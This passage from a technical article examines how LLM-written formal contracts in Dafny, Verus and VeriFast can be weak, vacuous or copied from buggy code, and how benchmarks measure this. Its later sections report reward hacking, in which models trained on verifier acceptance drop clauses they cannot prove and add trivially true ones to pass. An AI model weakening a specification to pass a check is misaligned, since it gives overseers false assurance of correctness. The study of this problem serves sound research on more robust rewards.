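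Silva and colleagues showed that 3,323 of 3,910 verified methods have weak contracts. The larger of the two source collections was meant to contain a strong and a weak contract for each problem, so this share does not estimate how often models write weak contracts. In a sample of 431 weak contracts, a body that only assigns default values to the outputs was enough to expose the weakness in about 69%. Some of those contracts may have had no postcondition. The rest needed a more specific wrong program, such as one that swaps two elements where the contract fixes a list's contents but not their order.

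### Frame conditions

The methods discussed so far only return a value. When a method also changes objects that existed before the call, its contract has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. The part that specifies what stays the same is called the frame condition.

Dafny's defaults are strict about which objects a method may change. According to the dafny-lang community, a method without a `modifies` clause may not write to any existing object, though it may write to objects that it creates itself. Even writing back the value that was already there counts as a change. Once a clause names an array, however, the method may overwrite all of it:

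```dafny
method Replace(a: array<int>, i: int, v: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures a[i] == v
{
  a[0] := 0;
  a[i] := v;
}
```

This method should store v at position i, and it does. It also sets the first element to 0, unless i is 0. Dafny accepts it because `modifies a` permits the extra write and no postcondition forbids it. A `modifies` clause can name a single field of an object, but Dafny has no equivalent for a single array element, so the contract needs another postcondition:

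```dafny
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && k != i ==> a[k] == old(a[k])
```

The expression `old(a[k])` is the value of `a[k]` when the method started, and `old` is easy to forget. A method that sorts an array in place needs the postcondition `multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`, where `a[..]` is the array's contents as a sequence. Without `old`, the clause compares the final array with itself and is always true.

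Verifying the callers offers some protection. After a call to `Replace` with the shorter contract, the verifier can't prove anything about the other elements. If the caller's proof depends on them, it fails, and the error points towards the missing clause.

### Contracts about memory in VeriFast

In languages such as C, a contract must also describe which memory a function may use. VeriFast, a verifier for C, Java and Rust, does this with separation logic, whose assertions can describe a piece of memory and grant the right to access it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should add a value to the end of a linked list. The precondition `llist(head)` means `head` starts a list without cycles and the function may access its nodes. The postcondition is the same statement about the result.

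That contract is good at catching memory errors. By default VeriFast reports memory that a function neither hands back nor frees, so a version that dropped the old list and returned an empty one would fail. But the contract covers only the list's shape, and the following function satisfies it too:

```c
node append_tail(node head, int val)
//@ requires llist(head);
//@ ensures llist(result);
{
  return head;
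}
```

It adds nothing to the list.

Fan and colleagues tested how well models write such specifications for 303 C functions from 60 programs, of which 50 came from VeriFast's repository and 10 were newly written. Each function came in three versions: one with English comments describing the intended state of memory, one with a formal contract, and one with a formal contract and further facts that the proof needs, such as bounds on integers. After pilot studies, the researchers kept one of eight prompting methods and three of ten models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o). The models could change both the code and the contract. At least two of the researchers then compared each of the 2,727 resulting contracts with the one in the input.

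| Input | Verified | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comments | 24.6% | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 29.5% | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Formal contract with further facts | 39.9% | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

All but two of the 116 weakened contracts came from English descriptions, where they made up about an eighth of the outputs. These models almost never weakened a formal contract they were given, so most of the loss occurred in translating prose into logic. The exact count is uncertain because the researchers initially disagreed on more than 275 of the contracts written from comments, which were ambiguous, and because the table includes contracts whose functions failed verification. "Equivalent" also means only that a contract matches its input. The comment for the list function says only that the input and output lists are acyclic,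 so a contract that permits `return head` would count as preserving the described behaviour.

### Programs that never return

Hoare's triples express partial correctness, which covers only runs that finish. Total correctness adds a proof that the program does finish. Without that proof, even a perfect contract accepts an infinite loop:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
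  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
  ensures r in s
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The loop condition is always `true`, so proving what holds after the loop means starting from a contradiction, from which both postconditions follow.

Dafny normally rejects this loop because it requires a quantity that decreases with every pass or recursive call and can't decrease forever. It can often infer a suitable quantity. The `decreases *` lines turn off this requirement. According to the dafny-lang community, functions and lemmas can't use `decreases *`, and any method that contains such a loop, or calls such a method, must include `decreases *` in its own contract. The missing termination proof is therefore visible to callers and can be found with a simple text search, though a filter that looks only for `assume` would miss it.

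Verus is less strict about executable code than about specification and proof functions, which must always terminate. By default, it also requires a `decreases` clause for executable loops and recursive functions. But Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes this as a lint, a check for likely mistakes, because it shows only that a function terminates if everything it calls terminates. A programmer can turn the check off for a function, a module or a whole crate (Rust's unit of compilation), so the setting may be far from the function it affects.

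### Overflow and running time

A program that terminates may still take too long. For example, a method could sort a list by trying every ordering until it finds an ascending one. This method always finishes and meets a complete contract for sorting, even with the `multiset` clause in place, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orderings. Less extreme inefficiency caused most of the verified AxDafny solutions that Breen and colleagues ran on competition tests to exceed the time or memory limits. A contract can bound the running time if the method counts its own steps in a ghost variable, but Dafny doesn't require such a bound.

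Whether a proof covers overflow depends on what the verifier's numbers represent. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer with no largest value, so (a + b) / 2 is always the average of a and b, apart from rounding. With Java's 32-bit integers, the same expression gives −147,483,648 when a and b are both 2,000,000,000, because the sum exceeds the largest representable number and wraps round to a negative one. A proof about Dafny's `int` therefore doesn't carry over to a version of the method that uses 32-bit integers.

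Verus and VeriFast check for overflow by default, so the proof tends to fail if a contract sets no bounds on the inputs. This is far better than silently accepting the code. Other set-ups ignore overflow. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Java contracts with the OpenJML verifier, configured to ignore overflow and rounding, and lists this among its limitations.

### Preconditions that are too narrow

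A precondition that no input meets makes a contract vacuous. One that some inputs meet can be nearly as bad if it excludes inputs that the program should handle:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
{
  t := s;
}
```

A sorting method can have a complete postcondition and still do nothing if its precondition requires the input to be sorted already. A verified caller must then either sort the list first or adopt the same precondition, which leaves the sorting to its own caller. The requirement often reaches unverified code that reads a file or a user's input.

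Flaws in model-written preconditions are less obvious. Misu and colleagues show a contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition allows only characters from "A" to "z", which excludes "+" and "~", although the method handles both. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter becomes some upper-case letter, so "b" may become "Q", and "B" may become anything. OpenJML accepted the contract. Repairing it takes a stricter postcondition and also a wider precondition, because no postcondition applies to "+" while the precondition excludes it.

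A precondition that is too wide is easier to notice than one that is too narrow, because it tends to produce an error instead of making the proof easier. In another of the *Verus-SpecGym* problems, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both omitted the guarantee that all but at most one of the input rectangles share a common point. Without it, the code has to work for inputs on which it can't succeed, so no proof is possible.

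Any `requires` clause in a small benchmark task is worth checking. In the study by Misu and colleagues, two raters judged that 70% of 350 Java methods needed no explicit precondition.

### Obvious and subtle properties

Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that models write "obvious" properties and miss "subtle" ones. His evidence comes from Alloy and TLA+, languages for describing and checking a system's design before coding it. Obvious properties fail when someone forgets a condition or an update, while subtle ones fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism, or events several steps apart. Wayne thinks obvious properties help people orient themselves, but most of the value of formal methods comes from subtle ones.

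The main example is an Alloy file from a project for sharing security data. It defines an import as allowed if the policy permits unsigned imports or the data is signed. It then asserts that an import is not allowed when neither condition holds, and that it is allowed when the data is signed. Both assertions follow from the definition, so checking them can only reveal a typo in it. The file also didn't compile. In the project's TLA+ file, one step records that an attack was detected and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever an attack has been detected.

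Wayne shows one project in detail and reports seeing the same problem in almost every AI-written specification. Properties of concurrent designs are also harder to write than contracts for short functions, but the pattern resembles the sorting contract that requires ascending order without requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input. That contract describes what a sorted list looks like but omits the clause that would rule out a program nobody had in mind, such as one that drops elements.

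Wayne takes seriously the objection that the users are at fault. Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, got a model to write a much better property for a storage system: whenever a client reads a piece of data, the version it receives is at least as new as every version committed earlier. Huang's expertise may explain the result, although the system already had a complete specification in another language. Wayne also gets more out of models than most of his clients do. But if good results require an expert, models do less to spread formal methods than advocates hope. Expertise also wasn't always enough, since Wayne and a client didn't get a good property when they explicitly asked Claude for a liveness property (that something eventually happens) or a property of how the state may change from one step to the next.

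Wayne warned that the article might be out of date by June 2026. Later work on short functions supports part of the reply. Prompts clearly matter. Misu and colleagues found that about a third of the accepted Java contracts from two existing sets of prompts had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% from another set. Advice on syntax seems to help less with missing content. When *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) added guidance on the specification language to its prompts, results improved, but complete postconditions remained difficult for leading models.

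Chance also affects whether a model writes a correct contract. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 produced a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and a correct one in different attempts at the same task. Dafny accepted the method body every time. Asking again can therefore help, but only if there is a way to pick the correct attempt without relying on the verifier.

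In a study by Misu and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote better contracts when it received feedback on their content as well as from the verifier. The agent ran with GPT-6.1 Sol on 120 short Java methods. With only the verifier's feedback, it produced a verified contract with an adequate postcondition for 60% of them. A postcondition was adequate if it accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs tested and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. When the agent could also see scores for these two properties on separate tests, the share rose to 75%. On a harder set of 120 methods, it rose from 25% to 41%. The tests came from running a reference implementation, which is missing when the model also has to write the code.

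## Contracts that restate the code

An underspecified contract allows wrong programs, but a contract that fully determines the program's behavior can also be wrong if its writer took it from the code. A mirroring contract restates the implementation's own computation, so an error in the code is also an error in the contract, and the code still passes verification.

### A leap-year rule that fails in 1900

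In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose a model forgets the exception:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: nat) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap == (year % 4 == 0)
{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

By Hoare's assignment rule, Dafny only has to prove that `year % 4 == 0` is equivalent to itself, which is true of any expression, even an incorrect one.

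This contract forbids the result `true` for 2023, so it isn't vacuous. It permits exactly one result for each year, so it counts as strong under Silva and colleagues' definition. The proof depends on the method's only line, so static coverage reports no gaps. But the method returns `true` for 1900, which is divisible by 4 and yet was not a leap year. The method is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests on recent dates would pass.

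This contract rejects a correct program, which a contract with a missing clause would still accept. If a programmer later adds the century rule to the code, the method returns `false` for 1900, but the contract still requires `true`, so Dafny reports an error for the corrected code.

### The strongest postcondition

Every program has a contract that restates its code. *LOUD* (2024) defines the strongest postcondition sp(C, P) of a program C and a precondition P as the strongest statement Q for which the triple {P} C {Q} holds. *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) describes it as everything that C can reach from a starting point that satisfies P. C satisfies this postcondition by definition, because the postcondition covers every state in which a run from such a starting point can end.

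Singleton, Leavens and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs*, give the rules for calculating it, which go back to Edsger Dijkstra. For assignments, sequences and branches they are:

$$\mathrm{sp}(x := E,\; P) = \exists v.\; x = E[v/x] \land P[v/x]$$
$$\mathrm{sp}(S_1; S_2,\; P) = \mathrm{sp}(S_2,\; \mathrm{sp}(S_1, P))$$
$$\mathrm{sp}(\text{if } B \text{ then } S_1 \text{ else } S_2,\; P) = \mathrm{sp}(S_1, P \land B) \lor \mathrm{sp}(S_2, P \land \neg B)$$

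Here v is the value of x before the assignment, and E[v/x] is E with v in place of x. In `IsLeap`, P is "true" and the old value of `leap` appears nowhere, so the first rule gives leap = (year mod 4 = 0), the same postcondition the model wrote.

A triple {P} C {Q} holds exactly when sp(C, P), the strongest postcondition, implies Q. For a fixed precondition, the contracts that a program meets therefore range from "true", the weakest, to sp(C, P). Both exist for every program, and writing either requires no knowledge of the task. A contract that copies the code ranks highest under any score based on how tightly contracts describe the code. *VeriEquivBench* includes a side task of this kind, in which a model receives a Dafny program and tries to write the strongest contract for it.

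If a program returns a wrong answer for some input, every contract it meets must either permit that answer or exclude that input, so none of those contracts is correct. Searching for stronger contracts that the verifier accepts will then only produce a more precise description of the bug.

Simplifying the result doesn't help. Singleton and colleagues show a Java function that compares a with b and returns −1, 1 or 0. The rules produce a clumsy postcondition that mentions a local variable and follows the code's branches. Their tool, Strongarm, reduces it to three readable cases, including that the result is −1 when a < b. If the programmer had swapped −1 and 1, the tool would have produced an equally readable contract with the values swapped. Strongarm inferred contracts for 75.7% of more than 2,300 methods in seven Java libraries, and a verifier accepted all of them. This shows that the tool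 describes code accurately, but not that the methods are correct.

The corresponding rule for a loop refers to itself and doesn't yield a finished formula. *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) therefore derives strongest contracts mechanically only for code without loops. An easy way to restate a loop in a contract is to define a recursive function that takes the same steps.

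### How the code gets into the contract

Models sometimes write contracts that restate the code even when a simpler contract is available. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and tests but no contracts. One method counts the distinct elements of a sorted array. The expert's postcondition is that the result equals the size of the set of elements. Claude Opus 4.5 instead defined a recursive function that goes through the array and adds one whenever an element differs from its neighbour. The two agree on sorted arrays, but for the unsorted array [1, 2, 1] the function gives 3 and the size of the set is 2.

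Of the 110 contracts, 106 were equivalent to the expert's. The other four differed from the comment in ways that matched the code. Three allowed inputs, such as an empty array, that the comment excluded but the code happened to handle. The fourth was for a search whose comment allows any position of x, but the contract required the first position, which is the one the code returns. Models therefore sometimes follow the code over the comment, but because these programs were correct, the results don't measure how often models would copy a bug.

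Tests can also mirror faulty code, and research on them gives a better idea of this problem. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, injected faults into 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault.

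The set-up favoured this outcome, because the model had up to six turns to revise a test until it passed on the faulty code. But a system that revises a contract until the verifier accepts it favours the same outcome. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. Fixing the fault would make them fail, just as correcting `IsLeap` makes its proof fail.

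Models don't always copy the code. *Specify What?* (2024) tested models on eight buggy C programs and found that the models' specifications largely followed cues from names in the code. A method called `IsLeap` might therefore lead a model to use the full calendar rule. But in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code was buggy. Newer models may behave differently.

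A model can also produce a contract that mirrors its code without reading the code, by writing both from the same misreading of the task. In one *VeriEquivBench* example, the task is to count the ways of arranging n players in a tournament bracket. The program computes 2ⁿ⁻¹ and the postcondition requires the same value, but 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of possible outcomes of the n − 1 matches in a fixed bracket. For three players it gives 4, although there are six ways to place them, or three if swapping opponents makes no difference. The program passed 85% of the model-generated unit tests for the problem.

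### Legitimate restatement

A contract that computes the answer can still be useful. In the earlier Verus example, `fibo` defines the Fibonacci numbers by recursion, but the code uses a loop, which could have been written to stop one step too early. The proof rules out that error by showing that the loop and `fibo` give the same result.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, recommends this approach in general. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he writes that an inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for an efficient one. In one experiment, Claude translated the compression library zlib into readable Lean code. The next step, still under way in February 2026, was to write an optimised version and prove that it was equivalent. The approach depends on the simple program being correct, and a reader who has forgotten the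 century rule would wrongly judge `IsLeap` to be correct.

De Moura also argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions that tests and code share, because these assumptions lead to obligations that nobody can prove. This works if someone states the property separately from the code. In `IsLeap`, the wrong assumption is on both sides of the obligation, so the obligation can still be proved.

For some tasks, the clearest description is a formula. A correct contract for leap years is:

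```dafny
  ensures leap == (year % 4 == 0 &&
                   (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
```

The natural code is the same expression as the contract, so the proof adds almost nothing. The contract itself is fine, but somebody has to compare its formula with the calendar. The MD5 checksum is a more extreme case because its definition is the long series of fixed steps that turns a file into a short code.

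A contract may also be written to document what existing code does. Singleton and colleagues wanted postconditions for tools analysing programs that call a library. A team that replaces an old payroll system may want the new one to reproduce every quirk. The old code's behaviour is then the intent, and that code's strongest postcondition is a good contract for the replacement, though it is not evidence that the old system calculated pay correctly.

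### Telling harmful copies from useful ones

Since a good contract can resemble its code, resemblance alone isn't a reliable warning. Three other criteria seem promising: whether the author derived the contract independently of the code, whether it is simpler than the code, and whether one can check a result against it without running the same algorithm. Here is how they fare on six contracts:

| Contract | Independent | Simpler | Checkable another way | Right for the task |
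|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: ascending, with the same elements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `fibo(n)` for a fast loop | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Leap years: full rule, taken from the calendar | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leap years: divisible by 4, taken from the code | No | No | No | No |
| Tournament: 2ⁿ⁻¹ | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sorting: ascending, after misreading "descending" | No | Yes | Yes | No |

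A simpler contract is easier to review but can still be wrong, as the tournament formula is, even though it is simpler than its loop. Checking the result by a separate method protects against slips in the algorithm. For example, a clause that counts elements will probably catch a sorting loop that drops one. A separate method doesn't protect against solving the wrong problem, as the last row shows.

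In these illustrative examples, independence is the only criterion that separates the right contracts from the wrong ones. It is also the only one that a reader can't judge from the file, because it depends on how the author wrote the contract. A system can make independence more likely by having a model write the contract from the task description before any code exists. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested something similar with ten real bugs from a Java library. Five models wrote code to check the program's results against a stated requirement, without seeing the program. These checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program, though their accuracy varied a lot between bugs and models.

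*VeriEquivBench* describes a task in which a program checks a visitor's route through a museum. When Claude wrote the contract together with the code, the contract required only that the result be one of four messages. A contract written before the code, from the task description, specified when each message applies. This is a single example, and a model prompted separately for the contract and the code can still misread the same sentence of the description both times.

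### CLEVER's rule against revealing the implementation

Benchmark designers have also had to deal with copying from the contract into the code. If a model has to write code from a contract, a contract that looks like a program gives away the solution. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 programming tasks in Lean, tries to prevent this with handwritten reference contracts in a "non-computable" form, which use quantifiers and logical connectives that Lean can't simply evaluate.

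In one task, the program must return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The direct contract equates the result with those two conditions. GPT-4o copied the conditions as its program, and the proof needed little more than unfolding definitions. After Thakur and colleagues rewrote the contract as a set of implications, GPT-4o wrote a program that compared the list with its reverse, but the model's proof failed.

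The rewritten contract, as printed in the paper, is also weaker. It requires that if the result is true, the list is a palindrome with a small enough sum. Its second condition, that the result is false if the list isn't a palindrome or the sum is too large, is logically equivalent to the first. The contract never requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it.

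The contract for adding x and y requires that result − x − y = 0, so that the model can't copy `x + y`. This was the only task that any model in the original study completed from start to finish, though later agents have completed dozens. The Fibonacci contract defines a relation between n and its Fibonacci number instead of a function, but a model can still turn the same recurrence into code. Thakur and colleagues left out MD5, whose contract would have had to describe the exact computation.

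Contracts that disguise the solution are also harder for people to check. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguably wrong reference contracts for 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 cases the error came from a pitfall of writing contracts in Lean, such as using "and" where "implies" was needed. The audit doesn't show that the rule against leakage caused these errors, but indirect wording can't have made them easier to spot.

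The ban on computable contracts addresses a different problem from mirroring. It is meant to keep a model from copying its code out of a correct contract, which would produce a correct program but spoil the benchmark as a test of reasoning. A mirroring contract is copied from the code and can repeat its bugs, and the ban doesn't prevent that. For example, the wrong leap-year rule can be written as "there is a whole number k such that year = 4k", which has a quantifier and doesn't look like the code, but still makes 1900 a leap year.

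### What VeriEquivBench's equivalence score establishes

*VeriEquivBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 2,389 problems and scores answers without a reference contract. To earn its equivalence score, the code must meet the contract, and the contract must permit no result except the code's. Ordinary verification covers the first requirement. For the second, a script generates another method, which for `IsLeap` would look like this:

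```dafny
method CheckIsLeap(year: nat)
{
  var leap: bool := *;
  assume leap == (year % 4 == 0);
  var value := IsLeap(year);
  assert value == leap;
}
```

The `*` stands for an arbitrary value, and the next line assumes that it satisfies the postcondition. Dafny must then prove that this value equals the method's result. If the postcondition of a maximum method is only `max >= a`, the proof fails because many values satisfy it. Dafny verifies the call to `IsLeap` using only the method's contract, so the script tests whether the contract permits no more than one result for a given input.

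A passing score therefore shows that for every admitted input, the contract permits exactly one result and the code returns it. This rules out postconditions with a missing clause and is a much stronger guarantee than verifier acceptance. But the score doesn't depend on the task description. `IsLeap` passes, and *VeriEquivBench* gives the tournament program as an example of a tight contract for code that doesn't answer the query. The score doesn't test the precondition either. A method with an impossible precondition would pass, because the script assumes the precondition too.

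The score can even encourage mirroring. For example, the added postcondition for failure mentioned earlier belongs to a method that looks for the first odd number in an array. It requires the index to equal the array's length when there is no odd number, because that is where the code happens to leave it. With this clause, the contract passed. Binary search can create the same problem. When searching for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6], a typical version finds the second 4 because it looks there first. A contract that accepts either 4 would fail the equivalence test, so it would have to specify which one the algorithm reaches.

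This makes low scores hard to interpret. Only 76% of the programs in DafnySynthesis, 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench received the equivalence score. Some of the contracts that didn't receive it were certainly too weak, but others may allow several right answers, or Dafny may have failed to find a proof.

*VeriEquivBench* adds a second step to check the contract against the query. Grok-4 reads the contract, works out the smallest program that would satisfy it, and describes the problem that program solves. Claude 4 then compares the description with the query. For the weak museum contract, Grok-4 described a method that approves every route, which makes the missing conditions obvious. For the tournament contract, it described counting the outcomes of a fixed bracket, which reveals the misreading.

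The step succeeded for 83% of a filtered set of contracts written from task descriptions. That figure is an indication of how often the step accepts good contracts, but not of how often it catches contracts that restate the code. The tournament example doesn't show this either. Claude 4 gave the match 5 out of 100, but the explanation printed with the score is about revenues at a ski resort and seems to belong to another problem.

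The benchmark's designers also banned recursive definitions from the contracts they generated, so that the contracts wouldn't reveal the implementation. The models under test had no such restriction, and the tournament contract relies on a recursive power function. Of the three proprietary models tested on a set of newly invented problems, GPT-5 earned the equivalence score most often, at 2.65%. Many of those answers were simplified programs that didn't do what the query asked, and simplified programs are easier to describe exactly.

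## How rewarding verifier acceptance favours weak contracts

Weak contracts become more common when a system keeps only the outputs that the verifier accepts. Any program that meets a contract also meets every weaker one, so weaker contracts are usually easier to prove. This can happen without the model preferring weak contracts or intending to deceive.

Suppose a model writes a weak contract in 10% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of the attempts with weak contracts but only 30% of those with full ones. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 9 with weak contracts and 27 with full ones. A system that retries until the verifier accepts an attempt will therefore deliver a weak contract 25% of the time, compared with 10% if it always delivered its first attempt.

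A leaderboard that counts acceptance can rank a model higher for writing more weak contracts. The example model scores 36%, while one that writes weak contracts half the time scores 60%. Training on accepted outputs compounds the effect. If a model learns to imitate its own accepted outputs exactly, each round triples the odds of a weak contract, and the share of weak contracts rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in four rounds.

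Reinforcement learning is less direct than this, but it pushes the same way. It scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the work on Dafny uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same task. The score $r_i$ of each answer gives it an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

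Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the only accepted answer in a group has a weak contract, training reinforces that answer and discourages the more ambitious ones that failed.

A model rewarded for verifier acceptance can weaken the contract if it writes the contract itself. If the contract is fixed but already weak, the model can learn to write code that does only what the contract requires.

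Developers saw the danger before they began training models directly on a verifier's verdicts. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck's *AlphaVerus* (2025) generates verified Rust code and improves by learning from its own accepted programs, without changing the model's weights. It filters out misaligned contracts and programs, because any degenerate example it kept would serve as a pattern for later ones.

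### Models that weaken their own contracts

In *Re:Form*, models learned to write weaker contracts when they were rewarded for verifier acceptance. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters had to add contracts and proof aids to Dafny programs that lacked both. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 3,000 examples, then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,500, with one reward for code that compiled and another for code that the verifier accepted.

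The models raised their acceptance rate by leaving out clauses they couldn't prove and by adding clauses that are always true, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. One program searches an n-by-n grid for the letter "p". The reference contract guarantees that the returned position is in the grid and contains a "p". The model trained on acceptance wrote a contract that guarantees only that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than n, so a program that always returns (0, 0) would satisfy it.

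As a remedy, the researchers added a reward for contracts at least as strong as the reference, which Dafny checks by proving implications between the two. The table gives results on 512 programs that the models had not seen in training, in per cent:

| Model size | Training | Accepted | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Fine-tuning only | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| | Acceptance reward | 92.8 | 20.7 |
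| | Acceptance and strength rewards | 65.8 | 30.1 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| | Acceptance reward | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| | Acceptance and strength rewards | 75.0 | 44.7 |
| 14 billion | Fine-tuning only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| | Acceptance reward | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| | Acceptance and strength rewards | 85.9 | 55.3 |

For the smallest model, training on acceptance nearly tripled the acceptance rate, raising it by 59 percentage points, but raised the share of strong contracts by less than 3 points. With the strength reward, acceptance was 7 to 27 points lower across the five model sizes, and the share of strong contracts was 9 to 19 points higher.

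The training curves show the share of strong contracts falling as training on acceptance continued, although the table doesn't show that share falling below its level before reinforcement learning. Few of the study's failures were trivial contracts, but this doesn't contradict the curves, because those failures came from the 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, and the main version of that model was trained with the strength reward.

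The remedy depends on the quality of the reference contracts, which verifier acceptance had already influenced. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them because it successfully converted 55 of 100 sample programs, more than any of the seven other models they tried. GPT-3.5 Turbo came second with 45, ahead of the newer o1 with 36, which suggests that the count did not measure the quality of the contracts. When Dafny rejected a program, the pipeline sent the error back to Claude, up to ten times. The debugging prompt asked for a corrected specification of the main function, and Claude could comply by deleting the clause that failed.

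The grid search also shows that a gap can survive the strength reward. The model trained with that reward wrote that a result of (−1, −1) means there is no "p", and that if neither coordinate is −1, the position contains a "p". The paper describes this contract as strictly stronger than the reference, but the contract as printed permits (−1, 3) for a grid that contains a "p", a result the reference forbids.

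### Rewarding contracts that reject wrong answers

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts on a set of wrong answers they should reject, instead of comparing them with a reference. It started from the fine-tuned *Re:Form* models and kept their task of adding a contract and proof aids to existing code.

To build the tests, a language model proposes inputs for a method, the system runs the method on them, and the model suggests plausible wrong outputs. For a maximum method and the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the real output is 5 and the wrong ones are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test pairs the empty array with 99, which is wrong because the method returns −1 for an empty array. Building 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250.

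The reward is the sum of four parts, and each counts only if the earlier ones succeeded:

- 0.05 if the output contains Dafny code.
- 0.15 if the code compiles.
- 0.30 if the verifier accepts it.
- 0.50 times the share of wrong answers that the contract rejects.

An accepted contract might require a non-empty array and guarantee only that no element exceeds the result. This contract rejects 3 but not 14 or 100, and it does not constrain the result for an empty array, so it scores 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. A contract that also guarantees that the result is in the array whenever the array is non-empty rejects three of the four wrong answers and scores 0.875.

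Vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false` reduce the whole reward to zero, as do `assume` statements and changes to the code. Without this rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for being accepted, while a full contract that compiled but failed its proof would earn 0.20. The rule leaves a similar incentive for contracts that are almost vacuous. For the maximum method, `ensures m >= -1` isn't vacuous, because it forbids −2, but it rejects none of the four wrong answers. It would still earn 0.50, more than the full contract that failed its proof. Huang and colleagues didn't test the zero rule separately.

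They did compare their reward with one in the style of *Re:Form*, using the same starting models and training data. On 232 programs assembled from programming-contest problems, the 7-billion-parameter models made eight attempts per program:

| | Programs accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reward for matching the reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Reward for rejecting wrong answers | 16.8% | 27.0% |

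The paper's headline 50% gain in acceptance is a relative increase, from 11.2% to 16.8%. These programs remained hard for every model tested. GPT-5.1 had more programs accepted (22.8%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong answers (26.3%), so the two measures rank the models differently.

Removing parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reward shows why training needs both the tests and the verifier. Without the tests, the share of wrong answers rejected in a single attempt fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for acceptance, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning. A contract that forbids every output rejects the right answer along with all the wrong ones, and only the reward for acceptance penalises this.

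Rewarding contract strength raised acceptance in this study but lowered it in *Re:Form*. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise to their programs having several methods (5.7 on average), because a weak contract on one method can make the methods that call it impossible to verify. Removing the tests in the ablation also lowered acceptance, which fits this explanation, but no experiment isolates the cause. If the explanation is right, larger programs provide some protection against weak contracts, except on the outermost method, which has no verified caller.

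One example of a weak reference is the contract for a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. Like the earlier contract for `Search`, it doesn't restrict when the method may report failure, and it rejects two of eight wrong answers. The model trained on the reference added a requirement that the method report success if the first item matches, and the resulting contract rejects five. Because this contract was already stronger than the reference, it earned the full reward, and covering the other items would not have increased it. The model trained on wrong answers wrote a contract that covers every item and rejects all eight.

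The tests avoid the ceiling set by a weak reference, but they rely on the given code being correct. The earlier leap-year method checks only for divisibility by 4, so it returns `true` for 1900. The tests would therefore label `false`, the correct answer, as wrong, and the reward would favour a contract that rejects it. Huang and colleagues state that they measure how well a contract fits the program, not whether it captures intent. That is a reasonable aim for code that somebody already trusts, but if the model had also written the code, the same reward would encourage contracts that mirror the code.

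### Models that exploit a contract they cannot change

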